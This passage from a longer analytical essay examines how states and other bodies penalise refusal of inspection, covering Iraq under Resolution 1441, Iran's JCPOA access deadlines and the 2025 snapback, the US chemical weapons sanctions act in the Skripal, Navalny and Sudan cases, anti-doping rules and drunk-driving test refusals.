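Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, while the United States was threatening to invade. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave the inspectors wider powers. They could stop all movement around a site, interview scientists abroad without Iraqi officials present, and enter presidential sites on the same terms as any other building.

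The Council decided that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations, a term from treaty law for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end an agreement. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. Under paragraph 4, Iraq would commit a further material breach if its declaration contained false statements or omissions and it also failed to comply with the resolution and cooperate fully in carrying it out.

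Read literally, paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441 set both a substantive condition, a false or incomplete declaration, and a procedural one, a failure to cooperate, for a further material breach. Blocking inspectors was therefore not enough if Iraq's declaration was accurate, nor was an omission enough if Iraq cooperated. But paragraph 3 required a complete declaration, so a serious omission was arguably a failure to comply in itself and could satisfy both parts of the test.

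Governments disagreed about what would follow a further breach. Blix and the head of the IAEA had to report any interference at once, and the Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The resolution recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences" but did not mention an attack or a second vote. On the day it passed, China, France and Russia declared that the resolution excluded "any automaticity in the use of force" and that the Council would have to take a position on any report. They noted that the United States and Britain had confirmed this in their statements.

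The American and British legal case rested on the Council's 1990 authorisation of force to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region. On this view, the ceasefire in Resolution 687 had only suspended that authorisation, and a material breach of the ceasefire revived it. Resolution 1441 had already found such a breach, and it required the Council only to "consider" any further breach, not to decide how to respond. Supporters could also cite the bombing of January 1993, which the Secretary-General at the time had said was within the Council's mandate.

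In a letter of 23 November 2002, Iraq argued that the 1990 authorisation had expired when its army left Kuwait and the formal ceasefire took effect. It pointed out that the Council had reserved any further steps to itself in Resolution 687. Many international lawyers also thought that only the Council could decide whether to end a ceasefire it had made. Britain's attorney general advised on 7 March 2003 that a second resolution would be the safest course, though a reasonable case could be made for using force without one. Ten days later he said publicly that the authority to use force already existed.

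The word "consider" is the best textual evidence for the American and British view. But the Council had little reason to reserve the assessment of a breach for itself if that assessment could not affect what happened next.

UNMOVIC's inspectors started work on 27 November 2002 and visited 411 sites, almost always without delay. Iraq's declaration ran to about 12,000 pages but answered few of the unresolved questions, and Blix told the Council in January that Iraq was cooperating better on access than on substance. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney 2008) lists published attacks on Blix, including one that called him a liar. The United States and Britain failed to win enough support for a second resolution, and invaded on 20 March 2003. Iraq had largely stopped refusing entry by then, and the invading governments instead justified the war by what they believed Iraq was hiding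 and by its failure to prove that it had destroyed its old weapons.

### Why a state without the weapons kept obstructing

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than a thousand people, searched the country without needing Iraq's permission. It reported in September 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by 1996. The group found some old chemical shells and concluded that Saddam had hoped to revive some programmes once the embargo ended. The group could not answer every question because looters had wrecked many sites.

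Iraq secretly destroyed most of its hidden weapons in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present, so when it later admitted having had them, it could not prove that they were gone. The Iraq Survey Group thought that Saddam also wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers a different explanation, based on the regime's internal records. The Iraqi leadership could not get the embargo lifted while it denied its past programmes. But each new admission also made relief unlikely, because it proved that the regime had lied before and suggested that it had more to hide.

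Events in 1995 support this account. In August Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and handed over a huge number of documents. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had an organised system for deceiving inspectors and began searching ministries and security offices for evidence of it. These searches led to the standoffs of 1996.

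Braut-Hegghammer also found that Saddam had trouble controlling his own officials. They still acted as if they had something to hide after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of one of her seminars. A government that has trained its officials to conceal things and punishes them for mistakes may struggle to make them stop concealing. When officials blocked inspectors, outsiders assumed that Saddam had ordered it, but a frightened official could have made the decision.

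Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, puts more weight on the promise that should accompany a threat. In his account, Saddam took the threats seriously and wanted relief, but by 1996 he had little reason to believe that cooperation would bring it. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the embargo should end once Iraq gave up its banned weapons. In October 1998, Congress made support for Saddam's removal US policy, and President Clinton signed the law on the day Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM.

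If Iraq expected the embargo to continue either way, refusing inspections added little to its punishment, while admitting inspectors exposed Saddam's security arrangements to a government that wanted to remove him. Pauly's account does not explain the winter of 2002–03 as well, because Iraq opened its sites then even though it had less reason than ever to trust the United States. The threat of invasion may have outweighed that distrust.

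Historians still disagree about whether fuller cooperation could have prevented the war. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Stieb (2023) divides them into two schools. If the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links with terrorists, as one school holds, convincing proof of disarmament might have made a difference. If it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, as the other holds, even perfect cooperation with the inspectors might not have saved Saddam's government.

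## Iran, 2015–2026: deadlines for access and sanctions that return unless stopped

The governments that negotiated with Iran deliberately wrote into their agreement something like the "reverse veto" that had protected the embargo on Iraq. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 14 July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The agreement set a deadline for opening suspect sites. It also let one dissatisfied government start a process that would restore the UN sanctions, and neither Russia nor China could veto their return.

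### Twenty-four days to open a site

The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement six days later and attached its text to *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. If the IAEA suspected, for example, that Iran was keeping undeclared uranium in a warehouse, it first had to explain its concern and ask Iran to clarify. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and the time limit for resolving the concern began with that request.

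Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on a visit, or on some other way to show that the warehouse held nothing forbidden. If they failed, the matter went to the Joint Commission, where Iran and the other seven parties had one vote each. The Commission had 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, and needed five votes to decide. Iran then had 3 days to carry out the advice.

The basic safeguards agreement sets no deadline for settling disputes over access, so the 2015 deal's deadline was a gain. It supplemented the Additional Protocol, which Iran had agreed to apply, by covering disputes that the protocol's rules had failed to settle.

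The Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision without the support of a Western member. A decision needed five votes, and the Western members had exactly five. After the United States left the agreement in May 2018, they had only four, so Iran, Russia and China could have blocked any decision by voting together.

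Even with five votes, the Commission did not have to order a visit. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American research group, noted that the Commission could choose a solution other than access. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the Commission would only "advise" on the "necessary means". The first exchange of questions and answers also had no time limit.

Critics in 2015 also thought that 24 days gave Iran too long to remove evidence. The delay was tolerable for work with uranium, which leaves traces that can survive a cleanup, as they had at the refitted Kalaye Electric workshop. It was a bigger problem for computer simulations of nuclear explosions, which the agreement also banned, because a hard drive can be removed from a building in an afternoon.

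### How a veto came to help the complainant

If Iran still kept the warehouse shut after 24 days, another party could complain that Iran had broken the agreement. The Joint Commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint, and foreign ministers could take another 15. A three-member advisory board could also give an opinion, which the Commission then had up to 5 days to consider. After that, the complaining government could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance".

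The notice set off the procedure known as snapback. Within 30 days the Council had to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member had proposed one after 10 days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the resolution passed, six resolutions on Iran from 2006 to 2010 would apply again when the 30 days ended.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto. Under snapback the same rule applied, but the Council voted on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so sanctions returned if the resolution failed.

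| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the Council | Shall we impose sanctions? | Shall we keep sanctions lifted? |
| Votes needed to adopt the resolution | Nine, with no veto | Nine, with no veto |
| Effect of one veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Effect if no vote takes place | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Ordinarily, if France proposed sanctions over Iran's refusal to open a warehouse, Russia could veto them. Snapback allowed France to file a complaint and then veto the resolution needed to stop sanctions from returning. Germany had no veto but could count on an ally to use one. The Geneva Protocol's presumption of aggression had worked in much the same way.

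Sanctions could return 89 days after the agency's written request (24 days for access, 35 for the dispute and 30 at the Council). Refused access was only one possible ground for restoring them. The agreement did not define significant non-performance, and a government could also complain about too much enriched uranium. Resolution 2231 did not require anyone to establish either charge. The Council had to vote once a party said it "believes" a serious breach had occurred, which made snapback easier to set off than either a procedural or a merits trigger.

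Under the resolution, the returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed while they were lifted, and the whole resolution was to expire on 18 October 2025. The Council also declared that the agreement should not set a precedent for any other state. Iran stated that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its own commitments. Reimposing sanctions would therefore probably end the nuclear limits they were meant to protect, though Iran would still have its older duties under the NPT.

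### The first refusals and a failed snapback

Nobody seems to have used the 24-day clock. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two places where it suspected Iran had used or stored undeclared nuclear material years earlier. It made the requests under the Additional Protocol, and Iran refused. On 19 June the Board voted 25 to 2, with seven abstentions, to call on Iran to cooperate. Iran agreed to the visits in late August, about seven months after the requests. Inspectors found uranium particles at both places.

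By then the United States had reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran had exceeded the agreement's limits on enrichment. In August 2020 Washington tried to trigger snapback, although it had left the agreement two years earlier. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant, which is true. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected its claim that it could still trigger snapback, and no vote took place. On a literal reading of the resolution, the lack of a vote should have restored the UN sanctions, and Washington announced that they were back in force. Almost no other government acted on the announcement, and the next administration withdrew it.

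Snapback was meant to work without anyone judging the complaint. In 2020, however, the other governments judged who was entitled to complain. Miller had warned of a similar problem with the Geneva Protocol.

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in June 2022. It still let inspectors into its declared enrichment plants, where it was by then enriching some uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

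### From the non-compliance finding to the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places, including the two it had kept closed to inspectors in 2020. It did not concern the enrichment plants, which inspectors were still visiting. On the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Libnanews (2026), inspectors were due to visit it the next day.

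Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and other targets from the morning of 13 June until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The first interruption of inspections was the agency's decision rather than an Iranian refusal. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and at the end of the month decided, for safety reasons, to withdraw all its inspectors.

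On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The law required the country's top security council to approve any inspection, and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran would judge requests case by case. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances.

Britain, France and Germany could use snapback only until it expired in the autumn. They offered to delay it if Iran returned to talks, admitted inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power station in late August to watch refuelling, but the three governments thought this was not enough and notified the Security Council on 28 August.

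The 30-day deadline seems to have led to some progress. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on "practical modalities" for inspections (World Nuclear News, *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*). It covered procedures for all of Iran's declared facilities, including those that Israel and the United States had bombed. Araghchi warned that the agreement would lapse if the old sanctions returned.

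On 19 September the Security Council rejected the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria supported it, nine members opposed it and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed to extend the arrangements by six months and lost by the same margin. The six old resolutions applied again from midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

The draft of 19 September to keep sanctions lifted was five votes short, so it would have failed even if nobody had held a veto. Sanctions still returned only because the Council was voting on whether to keep them lifted rather than whether to impose them. If the nine opponents had proposed new sanctions in the ordinary way, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia and China would have vetoed the proposal.

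### Whether the sanctions had returned at all

Iran, Russia and China called the snapback void. They argued that the three European governments had failed to give Iran the economic benefits it was promised and had not completed the dispute procedure, so they had no right to complain. On 18 October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired, along with the restrictions on Iran. The Europeans replied that they had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had been breaking the agreement for years.

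The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. It requires only a notice from a participant that believes another has failed to meet its commitments, and does not require the complainant to have kept its own. Nor does the resolution expire if the old sanctions have returned. The procedural argument against them is somewhat stronger, because the agreement called for a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier steps, and the process opened in 2020 never formally ended.

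No court or Council vote was likely to settle the matter. The IAEA has since acted as if the old resolutions apply. Its November 2025 quarterly report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), covered only the safeguards agreement. At the Board's request, the February 2026 report also covered Iran's duties under Security Council resolutions. Russia and China, both permanent members of the Council, do not accept that these duties exist, and the automatic vote that formally restored the sanctions could not make either country enforce them.

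Inspections continued at first. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that Iran had given access to "almost all unaffected facilities in Tehran" since the Cairo agreement, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. The bombed sites stayed closed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that the agency found Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, which Iranian officials had already called void.

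On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to adopt a resolution requesting precise information about Iran's uranium. The Board asked for quarterly reports on the uranium's location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

### A second war and the referral

According to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian, the agency warned Iran on 29 January 2026 that without information and access it could not conclude that all declared nuclear material was still in peaceful use. Iran replied on 2 February that, because of attacks and threats, normal safeguards no longer legally applied and were impossible in practice.

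That month satellite photographs showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the material, but Iran refused, saying the complex had been attacked unlawfully.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency once more halted its inspections. Satellite images from March and April showed that strikes had hit several nuclear sites, and on 29 March an attack severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab.

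On 10 June the Board adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that went beyond the finding of a year earlier. As the November report summarises it, the Board repeated that Iran had failed to explain the undeclared material. The Board added that Iran had failed to provide information about its declared material and access to it, and, using the wording of the safeguards agreement, that the agency was "not able to verify" that none of this material had gone into weapons. These additions were based only on what Iran had not shown the inspectors since the bombing.

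On 17 June Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum saying that a final deal would settle what to do with the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July. Over the summer, the agency repeatedly gave notice of inspections at a research reactor and laboratories in Tehran, but its inspectors did not get in.

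The Board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance 15 months earlier but, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes, had repeatedly put off the report. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* points out that the original finding came before the war and concerned uranium traces, not the bombed sites. The referral also cites the resolution of June 2026, so it covers both the traces and the bombed sites.

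Few people expected the Council to respond, and it had imposed nothing by late November. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Russia and China can veto any new sanctions under the Council's ordinary voting rule.

In the autumn of 2026 the only Iranian facility inspectors could visit was the Bushehr power station, which uses Russian fuel. The agency estimates that before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has not been able to check.

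Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another concern in the November report, about the plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared just before the first attack. No inspector has seen the plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out any visit to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. Grossi told the Board on 18 November that the agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

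### Iran's reasons and the answers to them

Iran argues first that the attackers created the gap in what the agency knows. Inspectors were visiting Iran's enrichment plants until Israel bombed the sites, and the United States, which joined in the bombing, and Britain are among the governments most insistent on inspection. Grossi agrees with part of this. He has said repeatedly that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, and the November report acknowledges that the attacks "created an unprecedented situation", as quoted by Hürriyet Daily News.

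Iran also sees the inspections as a source of military intelligence. According to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), Gharibabadi suggested that the real purpose of a visit might be to measure how well American weapons had worked. A list of what had survived, and where, could also help someone choose the next targets. The United States sits on the Board that receives the agency's reports, and the reports rarely stay secret. Reuters had seen the confidential report of 13 November by that evening, and an Iranian website published it.

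The agency can take this concern seriously without accusing its own inspectors of spying. The Board has asked where the uranium is as well as how much there is, and for a government at war, disclosing the location is more dangerous. Inspectors could confirm the amount to the Board and keep the location to themselves, but Iran would have to trust them to do so, and UNSCOM's history in Iraq gives Iran some reason not to.

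Iran maintains that it is judging each inspection request separately and has not refused inspection altogether. It points to Bushehr, and its foreign ministry said on 9 November that Iran was still meeting its obligations. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told reporters in September that Iran would cooperate "only to the extent that circumstances and safety permit".

The agency has answered that it will consider genuine concerns about safety and security, but that Iran cannot suspend the agreement in the meantime. Grossi has proposed gradual, technical steps towards a return and suggested to the Security Council in October that the Cairo agreement could be revised for this purpose. According to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026), the four Western governments told the Board that no technical obstacle now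 prevents access to the damaged facilities and that inspectors have long been ready to go.

### Can an attack excuse a refusal?

Najafi told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The phrase echoes the legal defence of force majeure. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state does not act wrongfully if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to perform a duty.

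Air strikes can make a duty impossible to perform. No one could fairly expect Iran to lead inspectors into a collapsed tunnel, or to admit them while bombs were falling. But the defence applies to each duty separately and lasts only while that duty remains impossible.

The defence is much less persuasive for paperwork. The IAEA's model agreement requires a state to send a special report if an unusual incident leads it to believe that nuclear material may have been lost. The bombing of a store of enriched uranium is an obvious example. Iran could tell the agency what it does and does not know without anyone entering a damaged building. The defence also does not explain the closure of the Tehran research reactor, since inspectors visited almost all the undamaged facilities in the city in late 2025. If vehicles could reach the tunnel entrance at Isfahan in February, it is hard to see why inspectors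 could not have gone that far.

Iran might rely instead on necessity, a defence for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The danger is clear after two bombing campaigns and the killing of Iran's leader. It is harder to show that Iran had no other way to protect itself, because it accepted in Cairo that inspections could resume under special procedures, then cancelled those procedures in response to resolutions rather than new bombing. The war that began in February 2026 has weakened this objection, since procedures agreed during a lull may not be safe under renewed attack.

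Retaliation is Iran's weakest ground for refusing inspection. A state may take countermeasures against whoever wronged it, but Iran's safeguards agreement is with the IAEA, which did not bomb it. Iran could also have withdrawn from the NPT by giving three months' notice and citing extraordinary events, but it has not. While it remains in the treaty, the other parties are entitled to the assurance it promised them.

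A fair rule would probably let Iran keep inspectors out of particular places while they are dangerous and withhold locations that an attacker could use, but still require it to account for its uranium and open undamaged sites. Otherwise, a cheating state could use one air strike to hide its stock for years. With no exemptions at all, a hostile government could bomb a rival's plants and then have the rival penalised for the resulting gap in the records.

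The attack makes a refusal weaker evidence of a violation, because most governments under bombardment would keep foreign officials away from their sensitive sites. If 90 per cent of violators and 70 per cent of compliant states would refuse in these conditions, then by the earlier arithmetic a refusal raises a suspicion of 10 per cent only to 12.5 per cent. Iran's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it is building a bomb, but the missing uranium is no less dangerous. For both reasons, the Board's words in June 2026, that the agency was not able to verify, are easier to defend than an accusation of diversion.

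### What the returning sanctions achieved

Access before and after snapback can be compared, although two wars make it hard to say what caused the changes.

| Period | Bombed sites | Undamaged sites |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 June 2025 | Regular inspections | Regular inspections |
| July and August 2025 | None | Bushehr, in late August |
| After the Cairo agreement, to November 2025 | None | Almost all those in Tehran |
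| Autumn 2026 | None | Bushehr only |

The return of sanctions made no visible difference to access at the bombed sites. Elsewhere, access improved slightly under the threat of snapback and for a few weeks after sanctions returned, then became worse than it had been before they returned. The second war is a more likely cause of this later decline than the sanctions, since the agency itself stopped work when that war began. But Iran had already cancelled the Cairo agreement three months before the war, citing the snapback and the Board's resolution.

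The threat of sanctions seems to have done more for inspection than the sanctions themselves. The Cairo agreement came during the 30 days when Iran could still hope to avoid them. Once they returned, the Europeans had nothing comparable left to threaten, and Iran had lost one reason to cooperate. The expiry date made this worse because it forced the three governments, two months after Iran had been bombed, to use snapback or lose it within weeks. Both sides favoured some kind of delay but could not agree on the conditions.

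The UN sanctions also added little to what Iran was already suffering. American sanctions had sharply reduced its oil trade since 2018, and Russia and China refused to apply the UN sanctions. By the autumn of 2026 Iran was also under a naval blockade. Another UN resolution hardly raises R, the penalty for refusing, for a country already at war with the Security Council's strongest member.

Supporters of snapback can reply that inspection was never its main purpose. Snapback restored the Council's ban on arms sales to Iran and its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium, and it gave European governments a legal basis for their own sanctions. An ordinary vote would not have produced these results.

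But it left Iran without a clear way to end the penalty. During the 30 days, the complaining government could have stopped the process by telling the Council that the problem was resolved. After that, lifting the sanctions requires a new Council decision, which the United States, Britain or France can veto. Even if Iran opened every bombed site to inspectors, it would have no assurance of relief. Saddam Hussein made the same complaint about the embargo on Iraq.

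## National laws and sporting rules that punish refusal itself

Iran has no assurance that admitting inspectors would end the UN sanctions. By contrast, the American Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991 lists the conditions a government accused of using such weapons must meet to avoid further sanctions, and accepting inspection is one of them. Some rules for athletes, drivers and companies go further and punish refusal itself. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide whether to punish refusal less severely than the offence it may conceal, equally severely, or more severely.

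### Accept inspection or face a second round

Under the 1991 act, the president must first determine whether another government has used chemical or biological weapons, within 60 days of the US government receiving persuasive information that it may have. According to the U.S. Code's *Control and Elimination of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2004), the president must consider, among other evidence, how willing the accused government is to admit a UN fact-finding team, so a refusal can count towards a finding of guilt.

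That finding triggers a first round of sanctions, listed in the U.S. Code (2011). The United States ends most foreign aid, arms sales, military financing and government credit, and stops exporting security-sensitive goods. A second round follows unless the president certifies to Congress within three months that the government has stopped using the weapons, has given reliable assurances that it will not use them again, and is willing to admit UN or other impartial observers. In the second round, the president must impose at least three of six further measures, which include a ban on American bank loans to the government, a ban on nearly all remaining exports, and a halt to flights by its state airlines.

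Suppose a government used sarin in the spring, then stopped and promised never to do it again, but kept inspectors out. The second round of sanctions would be due even if nobody could show that any sarin was left. This part of the act works like a procedural trigger, although the president can certify that "other reliable means" of checking exist, in which case inspection is not required. Letting inspectors in is not enough to avoid the sanctions, because the government must also meet the other two conditions.

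The sanctions can be lifted only after at least a year, and only if the government is compensating the victims. A government that denies the attack can hardly compensate them without admitting it. Accepting inspectors may therefore prevent the second round of sanctions, but it will not end the first.

### Russia and the waivers

In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The Trump administration agreed on 12 April that Russia was responsible but did not make the formal finding until 6 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia, the Skripal Poisoning, and U.S. Sanctions* (2019). DW's *US to impose sanctions on Russia over Skripal poisoning* reported an American official's warning that a "more draconian" second round of sanctions would follow if Russia did not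 give assurances and allow inspections.

Russia replied that it had already destroyed its chemical arsenal under international supervision. It called the American demand for inspectors "especially hypocritical" because the United States still had a large stockpile awaiting destruction, according to Radio Farda's *Russia Says U.S. Demand For Chemical Inspectors 'Hypocritical'* (2018). Russia could fairly raise the American stockpile, but the United States had declared it, and it had no bearing on whether Russia was hiding a nerve agent.

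In September, State Department official Manisha Singh told Congress that Russia could still escape the second round by admitting inspectors and giving verifiable assurances, according to The Moscow Times' *US tells Russia it could avoid Novichok sanctions* (2018). By then Russia had seen how mild the first round was. The act lets the president waive most sanctions by certifying that a waiver is essential to national security. The administration had used this power to continue foreign aid, space cooperation and many sensitive exports, including those to commercial customers. According to Export Law Blog, the sanctions left in full effect were unlikely to cause much concern.

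On 6 November the State Department told Congress that it could not certify that Russia had met the conditions, but the second round of sanctions took another nine months. Its bank loan measure covered only non-rouble loans to the Russian state and purchases of the state's new non-rouble bonds. American banks could still trade the state's existing bonds and deal with state-owned companies. The State Department said the measures could cut Russia off from billions of dollars of business, while *Grappling with latest round of US Russian sanctions*, an article in the freight industry publication FreightWaves, predicted little impact on most exports.

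A year later the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another Novichok agent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia* (2021), the first round of American sanctions again came with waivers, and the second was again late. The second round's main new measures were a ban on importing certain Russian firearms and tighter controls on nuclear and missile-related exports. Russia could have expected such measures, and a government seems very unlikely to open a secret weapons laboratory to inspectors to protect its firearms exports.

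The United States has applied the act in other cases with no more success. In 2013 it found that Syria had used chemical weapons but decided on sanctions case by case. In 2018 it sanctioned North Korea for killing Kim Jong Un's half-brother with a nerve agent, but the sanctions largely duplicated existing ones. In 2024 it found that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, according to the Federal Register (2024).

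### Sudan

The latest case is the closest to a dispute about inspection. On 24 April 2025 the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in its war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. The first round of sanctions took effect in June, but the State Department's *Determinations Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by Sudan* (2025) waived all of the cut in foreign aid and part of the export restrictions.

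The second round of sanctions took effect on 20 July 2026, about a year late. According to *Additional Sanctions on Sudan* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, it banned the export of nearly all goods except food, but waived the ban for anything outside the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. It also suspended flights to the United States by Sudan's state airlines and committed the US government to oppose international loans to Sudan.

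| Case | Finding of use | Second round due | Second round in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (Skripal) | 6 August 2018 | Early November 2018 | August 2019 |
| Russia (Navalny) | 2 March 2021 | Early June 2021 | September 2021 |
| Sudan | 24 April 2025 | Late July 2025 | July 2026 |

Sudan denies the charge and set up its own committee to investigate. The committee's interim report found no evidence of chemical weapons use at the places it examined (Flatoff, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, 2026). At the OPCW in July 2026, the American delegation said this inquiry could not replace independent verification and demanded immediate, unrestricted access for international inspectors. It also objected to Sudan's seat on the Executive Council (The National, *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences*, 2026).

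Sudan answered that it had invited American experts and that the United States had ignored the offer, according to the Sudan Tribune's *Sudan says U.S. ignored offer to verify chemical weapons allegations* (2026). Sudan's UN envoy had told the Security Council in June that an American team had inspected four sites and taken samples, but the American delegation told the OPCW that the United States had sent no investigators.

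American experts are not the impartial international observers the act mentions, though the president might have accepted their visit as one of the "other reliable means" of checking. The United States could also have demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but apparently did not. Without such a demand, Sudan can declare itself ready to cooperate with the OPCW and still not admit any inspectors.

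The act sets a high penalty for refusing (R in the earlier model) but lets the president reduce it to almost nothing. Some waivers have good reasons. Cutting aid to Sudan, for example, would have hurt civilians more than generals. But a government that has watched two or three of these cases will expect sanctions to arrive late and with large exceptions.

### The athlete who will not give a sample

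Anti-doping officials have far less discretion. Under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses a test faces a four-year ban, the same as for deliberate doping. When the World Anti-Doping Agency doubled the usual ban for deliberate doping from two years to four in 2015, it doubled the ban for refusal too.

The authorities must prove that an authorised official notified the athlete and that the athlete then refused or evaded the test. They do not have to prove that the athlete took a banned substance. The athlete can plead a "compelling justification", such as a medical emergency. An athlete who did not intend to avoid the test can get the ban for failing to give a sample cut to two years, and exceptional circumstances can shorten the ban in other cases.

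The Chinese swimmer Sun Yang was banned under these rules after a member of his entourage used a hammer to smash the container holding his blood sample in September 2018. Sun argued that the collectors had not shown proper credentials. The Court of Arbitration for Sport held that he should have let them keep the sample and challenged their credentials afterwards. A Swiss court set aside his first ban because of doubts about one arbitrator's impartiality, but a new panel banned him in 2021 for four years and three months.

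A deliberate cheat therefore faces no lighter a penalty for refusing than for testing positive, and is better off taking a test that might miss the drug. The rules are weaker on missed tests. An athlete who is not at home when the tester calls gets a warning, and only three such failures within a year bring a ban, normally of two years. An athlete with a drug still in the blood is thus better off not answering the door, provided that nobody can prove it was deliberate.

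An athlete can hand over a sealed sample and argue about it later, because the laboratory can discard the sample if the athlete wins. Requiring a government to comply first and object afterwards demands much more, because inspectors who have been inside a command bunker will still know what they saw there even if the objection succeeds.

### The driver who will not blow

In the United States, the law treats anyone who drives as having agreed to an alcohol test after a lawful arrest for drunk driving. A driver who refuses usually loses their licence for a time, whether or not they were drunk. The state has to show that the police had good grounds for the arrest, asked for the test and, in most states, warned the driver of the consequences of refusing. Drivers can challenge any of these points or show that they were physically unable to give a breath sample.

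The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that about 22 per cent of arrested drivers refused a test in 2005, ranging from about 2 per cent in Delaware to about 81 per cent in New Hampshire. Delaware suspended licences for a year for a first refusal and three months for a failed test, while New Hampshire suspended them for about six months for either. This difference is consistent with the argument that drivers refuse less often when refusal carries a heavier penalty than failure. But Florida also penalised a first refusal more heavily, with a suspension of a year against six months for a failed test, and supporters of a 2025 law there put refusals at nearly 40 per cent. Police practice, lawyers' advice and the way each state counts refusals also affect the figures.

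A driver also stands to lose more than the licence. A failed test gives prosecutors a number to show a jury, and a conviction can mean jail, a criminal record and higher insurance. A drunk driver may sensibly refuse the test and accept a longer suspension to keep that number out of court. Prosecutors can usually tell the jury about the refusal, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1983, but jurors may find it less convincing than a reading of twice the limit.

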